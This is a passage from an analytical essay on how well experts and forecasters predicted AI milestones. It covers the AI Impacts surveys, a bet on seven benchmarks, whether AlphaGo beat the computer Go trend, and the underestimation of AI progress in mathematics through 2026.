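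Another reader doubted that there was a difference in kind, because even someone who uses the last ten years to predict how late this year's Christmas presents will be has to judge that this year is like the others. A third had rarely been confused about what people meant and would have been content with "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". I think Kokotajlo made his best point in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he said that the term "reference class" at least prompts people to ask which class is being used and why.

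### Lists fixed in advance

Forecasters have much less room to pick milestones that favor their own view if somebody fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes. The best-known list of this kind comes from the surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. They repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and with a larger group in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the last round covered 39 tasks, and each person answered for only four of them, which still produced about 250 estimates per task. Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks, including any they thought machines could already do.

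AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its results were still unpublished in July 2025, when Grace told AlexChalk that they should be out soon (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025).

The list's main advantage over relying on memory is that it includes milestones few forecasters would recall, such as folding laundry, assembling Lego and beating people at the video game Angry Birds.

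In June 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly* by comparing the year AI managed each one, as best he could tell, with the researchers' median date. He counted six tasks as early and six as late against the 2016 dates, and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right". A recount of his table gives seven late, if a miss of half a year counts as on time. AI managed two of the seven a year late and had not yet managed the other five, whose dates had passed.

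That balance was partly due to when he looked. Many of the tasks had a forecast date of 2026, so in June 2023 they could be early or undecided but not yet late. By the end of December 2026, the forecast dates of 28 of the 32 tasks will have arrived.

Some outcomes are now clear. AI has proved theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, which the 2016 researchers expected in 2066. A system that can do that can presumably also match the best students in the Putnam competition, which they expected in 2051. The five overdue tasks count as late whatever has happened since. They are telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry as well as the best humans. The tally against the 2016 forecasts is then:

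| Outcome | June 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 8 |
| On time, within half a year | 3 | 3 |
| Late | 7 | 7 |
| Undecided or dependent on a judge | 16 | 14 |

The last row has enough milestones to change the result. It includes translating as well as a fluent amateur, reading a text aloud indistinguishably from a person, and writing a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift. Whoever grades these has to decide which languages count and which listeners the machine has to fool.

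Even tasks that look settled can be disputed. Alexander marked 3D video and speech transcription as achieved in his 2016 table but not in his 2022 table. If the 2022 table is right, two of the early cases drop off the list. He marked StarCraft as unreached, although DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional players by 2019. But Grace and colleagues describe the task as top play from video of the screen, and AlphaStar received its information from the game's software. A strict judge might also ask whether a machine has to choose its own theorems, since both of the famous proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had posed.

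The survey's two ways of asking for a date can also change a grade. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that under one wording, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI could do a shop assistant's job by 2043. Under the other, about 85% of the answers were earlier than 2043.

### Why the 2022 forecasts did worse

Alexander found that AI did nine tasks earlier than researchers had forecast in 2022, and none on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. Three of the nine shouldn't count, because AI had already done them before the survey. For instance, the poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027.

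The other six are real forecasting failures. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, achieved five of the tasks at once. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years, so the forecast ratios are between about 0.03 and 0.06. Compared with the 2016 forecasts, ChatGPT was a year late on two of these tasks and four years early on the other three.

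Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast dates would have stayed the same if they had kept to them, and moved back six years if they had simply repeated the same wait. The median shift was three years. Habitual answers could have looked accurate in 2016 and foolish in 2022 without any change in the forecasters' skill. The forecasts were also little help in predicting which tasks AI would do first, since the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

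Grace and colleagues report that researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023, with ChatGPT released in between. The forecasts became earlier for 21 of the tasks and later for 11.

The cases on a fixed list also aren't necessarily independent. Of the 11 tasks in Alexander's 2016 table that AI had achieved, ChatGPT achieved five, so a forecaster who counts those as five separate surprises is counting one product five times.

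### A bet on seven milestones

A forecaster can also choose milestones for what they would reveal about a larger question. Barnett and Besiroglu did this in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), a response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They picked seven milestones that they thought would be trivial for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and very easy for a system a few steps short of it. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would be reached by the start of 2026, or at 3:1 odds in their favour for 2030.

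Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline, and both paid. Barnett had already gone through the list and found most of it wanting:

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
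| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there easily if it lasted another 3.5 years |
| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
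| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Still thought the bet was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles from Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and downloaded the problems only after an AI did unexpectedly well on them. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look very hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old.

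Bayes' rule shows why a milestone has to be more than impressive to be diagnostic:

new odds of short timelines = old odds × P(milestone | short) / P(milestone | long)

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 30% probability and thinks a milestone is 90% likely if timelines are short. If the milestone is 30% likely when timelines are long, seeing it happen raises the probability of short timelines to 56%. If it is 80% likely when timelines are long, the probability rises only to 33%. Barnett later thought most of his benchmarks were of the second, less informative kind. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader told him that losing the bet should have moved him to 2025–2029, and he disagreed.

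People also disagreed about the physical tasks, but for a different reason. Some who expected AGI soon thought it could arrive, and even take over, before any robot could do the dishes, so they didn't see the lack of a dishwashing robot as evidence of long timelines.

By 2025 AI had met the benchmark and mathematics items, but not the dishes or Tesla's 100,000 miles. For forecasting the housework robot, the dishes matter more than the rest of the list. The criteria require a robot to make errors in fewer than 1% of full tests, take at most 120% of the time a person takes, and use no pre-programmed movements. The dishes, along with laundry and Lego from the 2016 survey, are household-scale tasks that other people chose and wrote down before the outcomes were known. By June 2023 robots had managed none of the three. The laundry forecast was five and a half years. Figure's robots were still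 slow with towels in September 2026, so the forecast ratio is already at least 1.8.

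## How early AlphaGo came, and by what measure

How early AlphaGo came depends partly on which match counts. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full 19×19 board without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and in May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

### What people had forecast

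The idea that AlphaGo came ten years early comes from the paper that announced it, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away", citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said "at least a decade" in 2000 or 2002 was right, so only the 2014 work, a Wired article, can support the idea that AlphaGo came ten years early.

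In that article Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would need "maybe ten years" to win without a handicap. He added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, which gives a forecast ratio of about 0.18. Using the Fan Hui match instead gives 0.14, and using the Ke Jie match gives 0.30, so AlphaGo was very early by Coulom's forecast whichever match we use.

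Other people had expected it sooner:

- Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, thought a world-champion-level Go machine possible within ten years. Hsu (2007), in *Cracking Go*, expected it to win by brute force, as Deep Blue had.
- The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go in 2011 and got superhuman play in four years.
- Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written game-playing programs for decades, found a win over the grand masters plausible "soon", according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014). Ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime.
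- Michael Bowling, whose AI had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

Bowling's and Yamashita's forecasts come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the day before the Lee Sedol match. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and thought that people who called the result a shock had selectively cited the pessimists.

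Hsu and Bowling each gave a latest date, and AlphaGo arrived before both. Hsu was right about the date but not the method, since AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol came a year later than Yamashita forecast, making the wait about 1.25 times as long as predicted. AlphaGo's reputation for being a decade early therefore rests mostly on one guess, which was given reluctantly.

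### The record of computer Go

Amateur Go players climb from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can take a handicap of several stones, which are free moves at the start, and one stone makes up for about one amateur rank. Nick Wedd, who runs the website computer-go.info, collected the public matches between people and leading programs. These are some of the programs' wins on the full board:

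| Date | Program | Opponent | Program's handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Young amateurs, 5 dan | 17 stones |
| 1997 | HandTalk | Trainee professionals | 11 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8 dan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 7 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 |
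| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, professional 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, professional 9 dan | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | None |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | None |

The progress after 2006 came from Monte Carlo tree search. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces, but nobody could write a good scoring rule for Go. A program using Monte Carlo tree search gets round this in four steps:

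1. It picks a promising move, or a line of moves, from the current position.
2. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records who won and updates the win rate of every move on the way to that position.
4. It adds a position to its tree of possibilities and starts again, spending more time on lines that have been winning.

The program needs to know little more than the rules, and it improves with more computing power. Go programs before 2006 could not make good use of extra power. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that faster processors had made little difference to these programs since about 2000.

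Over the longer run, Go programs gained about one rank a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found slightly slower progress in the contests of the 1990s, and close to one rank a year for the program Zen on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other. But the handicap programs received against top professionals stayed at four stones from 2012 to 2015, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that progress had slowed.

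We can use these figures to estimate when a program should have caught up. On Wedd's scale, a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan, a professional 2 dan equals about an amateur 6.7 dan, and a four-stone handicap is worth 3.5 ranks. The programs that won some of their four-stone games against 9-dan professionals were therefore about amateur 5.5 dan. That fits another 2015 result, in which an amateur 6 dan beat Zen 3–1 without a handicap.

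Fan Hui was only 1.2 ranks above that level. At one rank a year from March 2015, a program would have matched him around May 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat him. For a player of Lee Sedol's rank, the answer depends on where the projection starts:

| Projection | Program matches a 9 dan | AlphaGo's win in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| From March 2012, one rank a year | September 2015 | Half a year late |
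| From March 2015, one rank a year | September 2018 | Two and a half years early |
| From March 2015, at the 2012–2015 rate | Never | No finite answer |

The middle row seems the most reasonable because it uses both the latest result and the long-run rate. Coulom's estimate of ten years implied progress of about a third of a rank a year. That was pessimistic compared with the long-run rate, but understandable because the handicap had not changed in the previous two years.

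The plateau was ending before DeepMind announced its result. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network in 2014 that beat an older program, GNU Go, in 86% of games without searching ahead. That December, MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Facebook's program, darkforest, gained two or three ranks in a few months.

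### Yudkowsky and Brundage

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed this claim to the paper by Silver and colleagues, which had reported what people thought rather than a measured trend. At one rank a year, ten years of progress would be ten ranks, but the programs of early 2015 were only 3.5 ranks below the best professionals.

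Yudkowsky's broader argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo having come a full ten years early. He took AlphaGo as a sign that human intelligence might be less complicated than people had supposed, and that existing algorithms were reaching some of its foundations. He also thought it refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him arguing that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". On this view, a forecaster could know about all the earlier components and still fail to predict the jump in performance.

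Brundage thought the jump would look smaller after accounting for DeepMind's resources. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics chips, which run neural networks quickly) against Fan Hui. Brundage found no other Go program at the time that used more than about 36 CPUs, although Facebook's used 64 GPUs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, including some experts in computer Go, while individuals, pairs and university groups had written most other programs. AlphaGo also had 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server to learn from.

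Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore means comparing the best work of a large, well-funded team with that of one programmer. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the published results. But he thought forecasters should have expected some gain once a big company took an interest, and that nobody had modelled the trend well enough to say whether AlphaGo beat it after adjusting for that gain. About a year earlier, game-AI experts had agreed at a meeting that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

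### How much was hardware?

The match records give some reason to doubt that hardware explains most of it. In August 2008, MoGo ran on 800 four-core machines and still needed a nine-stone handicap. AlphaGo's GPUs probably gave it far more computing power than MoGo had, but Go programmers had used very large computers before. Wedd cites the two-core laptops at a November 2014 event as an example of how much the hardware varied. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because those games were on a small 9×9 board.

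Elo ratings allow a rough estimate of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. A 230-point Elo lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to about one amateur rank. AlphaGo on a single machine gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games. That puts it about 4.4 ranks ahead, with 3.5 from the handicap and 0.9 from the win rate. The version on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which adds another 0.9 and brings the total to 5.3 ranks.

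Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 CPUs, so giving it 1,202 would have meant about five doublings, worth at most 500 points, or two ranks. The remaining three ranks, or about three years of ordinary progress, would come from the neural networks, the GPUs they ran on, the data and the people. Games between programs may exaggerate these differences in strength.

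Brundage and the neuroscientist Christof Koch drew different conclusions about hardware from the same tests. Koch wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* that spreading AlphaGo over many machines had improved it only marginally. Brundage stressed that hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Koch considered only the step from one machine to many, which added about one rank. Most of the gain came from adding processing power within a single machine.

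Brundage also pointed out that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. But DeepMind gave AlphaGo two seconds a move in that test, while Crazy Stone's rating came from a tournament in which each program had about five seconds a move. With equal time, AlphaGo's lead would have been larger.

The best evidence for the new method is a test in which one of AlphaGo's networks chose moves from the current position without any search. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network had won 11%. Hardware during play can't explain that difference, although DeepMind's resources for training probably helped.

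The tests also helped Brundage forecast the match with Lee Sedol. He extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of computing per move and estimated AlphaGo's rating at roughly 3,500, about Lee's level, without counting any improvements since October. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. Lee, who had judged AlphaGo by its five games against Fan Hui, expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

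Three kinds of data would go a long way towards settling the disagreement:

- Games against people, with equal thinking time, by AlphaGo and its rivals on the same hardware. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. If either came within a rank of AlphaGo, hardware would explain most of the jump.
- The people, money and training computation behind each leading program, year by year. These would show whether strength had risen in step with effort.
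- DeepMind's internal results. Steady gains across many designs would favour Brundage, whereas a final design several ranks better than the second-best would favour Yudkowsky.

Computer chess had a similar puzzle in 2008, which could be resolved with a comparison that doesn't exist for AlphaGo. Ratings on a Swedish list jumped just as the testers added both faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3. Grace compared that list with two others that had kept their hardware the same. Ratings on those lists also jumped, but by about 120 points less. The programs on the Swedish list also gained about 120 points on average. So the new computers accounted for about 120 points of the Swedish jump, and Rybka 3 for the rest.

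### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured sudden jumps in other technologies. It divided the progress made in one step by the previous yearly rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation counts only jumps of at least ten years and classes those of 100 years or more as large.

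Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten or more years of progress, and 12 had a large one that clearly departed from the earlier trend. The causes included nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, these rates are closer to an upper limit than to a base rate for technology in general. Large, clear jumps were also rare, at about one per thousand years of each trend.

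*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. The largest in chess was four years, in 2008. Go was not among the completed cases, although Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts as saying that Go strength, adjusted for hardware, was "particularly important" to check. By AI Impacts' formula, going from 5.5 dan to 9 dan in the year to March 2016 is a jump of two and a half years. Using AlphaGo's 5.3-rank lead over Crazy Stone instead gives about five years, and neither figure is large enough to count as a discontinuity in the study.

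Go programs improved slowly across the range of human ability, taking more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968, better-than-beginner play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. The range from 30 kyu to 9 dan spans 38 ranks, so programs gained at most 1.3 ranks a year on average.

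Brundage suspected that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, because added hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. This is compatible with small teams having taken decades to cross the human range. Their computers were slow and they had to find the methods as they went, but a large team arriving late could cover the last part quickly.

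### What AlphaGo supports as an analogy

AlphaGo is good evidence that a rise in effort can make both expert opinion and a measured trend out of date. Coulom's guess and the plateau at four stones both came from a field of small teams. A forecaster using AlphaGo as an analogy should therefore ask how much effort produced the current trend and whether that effort is about to grow several times over. Adjusting for hardware and staff helps explain AlphaGo's result, but forecasting a date also requires predicting when a company will decide to spend the money.

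For the housework robot, much of that rise in effort may already have happened. Several companies are building household robots, so one more well-funded team would raise the total effort less than DeepMind did in Go. The analogy would be stronger if only a few researchers were working on some part of the problem, such as handling wet dishes.

We can infer much less from AlphaGo about tasks without a good simulator or a clear score. To train the network that judges positions, DeepMind generated 30 million games in which AlphaGo played itself, and the rules of Go determined the winner of each. Figure's robot needed a minute and a half to tidy a living room. At that speed, 30 million attempts would take one robot about 86 years, or a thousand robots about a month, if the rooms reset themselves. In practice, somebody would have to scatter the toys again after each attempt and judge whether the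 room was tidy. More money would buy more robots and more people to do this, but we can't estimate from AlphaGo's record how much sooner the housework robot would then arrive.

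## Why forecasters missed AI's progress in mathematics

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are much better documented than those for Go, where the evidence is a handful of remarks. Between 2021 and 2026, several groups recorded predicted scores, dates or probabilities before the results came in. Nearly all of them expected slower progress than occurred.

### MATH and the Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started a forecasting contest. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, estimated the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June for the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

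The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%. AI had made nearly four years of expected progress in less than one, a forecast ratio of about 0.23. The result came out on the day the 2022 forecast fell due, so that forecast would have looked far better if the result had come out a day later.

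The forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where AI scored 68% against a forecast of 57.1%, and by a smaller margin on a video benchmark. But AI fell somewhat short of their forecast on recognising images altered to fool it.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which might explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

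The next large set of forecasts came from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

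| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely outcomes are harder to attribute to chance than one. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes surely weren't independent, since a better language model raises all of these scores together. But however strongly they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed 2.3%, the superforecasters' probability for the least likely one.

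The error in the MATH row is the hardest to excuse, because most of the tournament took place after the 50.3% result. The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They predicted that machines would capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the experts' more accurate AI forecasts don't mean they were better forecasters overall.

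Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed about AI's chances at the Olympiad in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their estimates. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and AI would get four attempts. Metaculus was also at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, were at 58% until one of Christiano's readers bet the price down to 40%.

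In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Both failed on the sixth, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem that year. In January 2026, a forecaster writing on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the next Olympiad. That July, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. The forecaster had also given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal during 2026. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and the forecaster judged that this exceeded the prediction in spirit. It was less clear whether AI could have written the papers unaided.

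### FrontierMath and the open problems

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions for FRI's LEAP panel, including some on harder mathematics (LEAP, 2025). In Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the corresponding figure for 2030 as 20% and reports that 23% of the experts expected AI to have solved the FrontierMath benchmark by then.

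Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, was more optimistic than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scores his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

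Some people did expect rapid progress. In July 2025, traders on the Manifold market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41%. On another market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, traders gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. Both markets had fewer than 50 traders, so they are better evidence that good forecasts existed than that Manifold reliably produces them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics that month, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

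AI researchers were much further off. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 of them in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an open problem on the scale of a Millennium problem was about 2054. Metaculus forecasters moved in the wrong direction. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the question that requires a journal publication, was December 2033. By June 2026 it had moved to December 2035, although AI had improved a great deal in between. There were 14 forecasters at the first date and 17 at the second, so a few new forecasters could have caused the shift.

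That same month Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*, reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the equations of fluid flow. Less than three months later OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had launched the system that produced it after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, but The Pioneer quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any". By OpenAI's account, the agents had their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the computer check took another 17 hours.

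In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a fluid stirred by a precisely tuned outside force "blows up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's wording allows such a force, but many experts consider it a loophole. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the version without a force. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that its Lean proof of about 600,000 lines assumes the result of a numerical calculation, which the pair had not yet released. As of 21 November, only the forced version had a complete computer check. A forecaster whose criteria follow the institute's wording can date the milestone to September 2026, but one whose criteria rule out an outside force should treat it as unfinished until the calculation appears.

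On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls calling the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, and having to reconsider six weeks later. One manuscript concerned a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge begins his timeline of the steps towards his proof with another of that day's announcements.

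Even so, hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Days before the announcement, Metaculus's central estimate was 2035, and Häggström notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as late as July. He adds that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Claude did no better, estimating a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Its estimate did not account for the possibility that the question was asked because a proof already existed.

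Several of these forecasts gave a date, or allow one to be worked out, so they have forecast ratios:

| Milestone | Forecast | Arrival | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | Hypermind, August 2021: June 2025 | June 2022 | 0.23 |
| An open problem like a Millennium problem | AI Impacts, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |
| A Millennium problem | LEAP experts, September 2025: about 2038, by interpolation | September 2026 | 0.08 |
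| The Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, July 2026: the 2040s | November 2026 | Below 0.03 |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, mid-November 2026: 2035 | November 2026 | About 0.002 |

The two Riemann rows show a weakness in the forecast ratio. If forecasters keep predicting a distant date until the day a milestone arrives, the later they make the forecast, the closer its ratio is to zero. Applied to a ten-year forecast for the housework robot, a ratio of 0.002 would mean a robot next week. A ten-year forecast needs ratios from forecasts made about as far ahead. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and it took ten. That ratio is 0.2, which would bring the robot forward to the end of 2028. But this ratio comes from only one milestone, and a famous one.

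### Where the forecasts went wrong

Many forecasters treated the age of a problem as a measure of how hard it would be for AI. But the Millennium problems' record of one solution in 25 years reflects only how fast human mathematicians solved them with the methods and hours they had. OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents on its set of problems for 88 hours. That is up to about 100 years of continuous work, compared with the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its list. Calendar years are a poor unit for forecasting when the amount of work done in a year can increase that much.

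The rate wasn't constant for people either. In its September statement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that breakthroughs in the surrounding field had increasingly raised hopes in recent years that someone would soon settle the problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been extending work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing fluids that blow up under a force. A forecaster who averaged over 25 or 90 years gave the last few years, when these tools were available, no more weight than the decades before.

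It is easy to make the same mistake about housework, where fifty years of failed robots mainly show that the old methods didn't work.

The low early scores misled people in a different way. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress looks like on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 percentage points in the first year, and the scores rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. Measured in doublings, the forecast was 0.9 and the actual growth was 2.9, about three times as much. Thinking in percentage points therefore explains a good part of the miss, but not all of it.

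Forecasters also missed the progress partly because a first score depends on how hard people have tried. The 6.9% on MATH came from an outdated model, and few people had attempted the benchmark. Christiano made a similar point about the Olympiad, writing that there was essentially no trend to extrapolate and that investment in theorem-proving had historically been low. Go was in much the same position before DeepMind started working on it, and a forecaster could have asked in 2022 what would happen if the big laboratories took up the Olympiad. They did, and their systems reached the gold-medal standard within four years.

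By 2025 forecasters had a trend to use, but they had trouble deciding whether to believe it. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often split the difference between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one, so those forecasts were too low. Splitting the difference is sensible when two trends are equally credible, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues.

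Forecasters also had few examples of comparable speed in mind. One of Steinhardt's readers later suggested that forecasters could have checked how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks after release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what happened on MATH. That one case would have justified giving a score of 50% on MATH more than a tiny probability, though not forecasting it outright.

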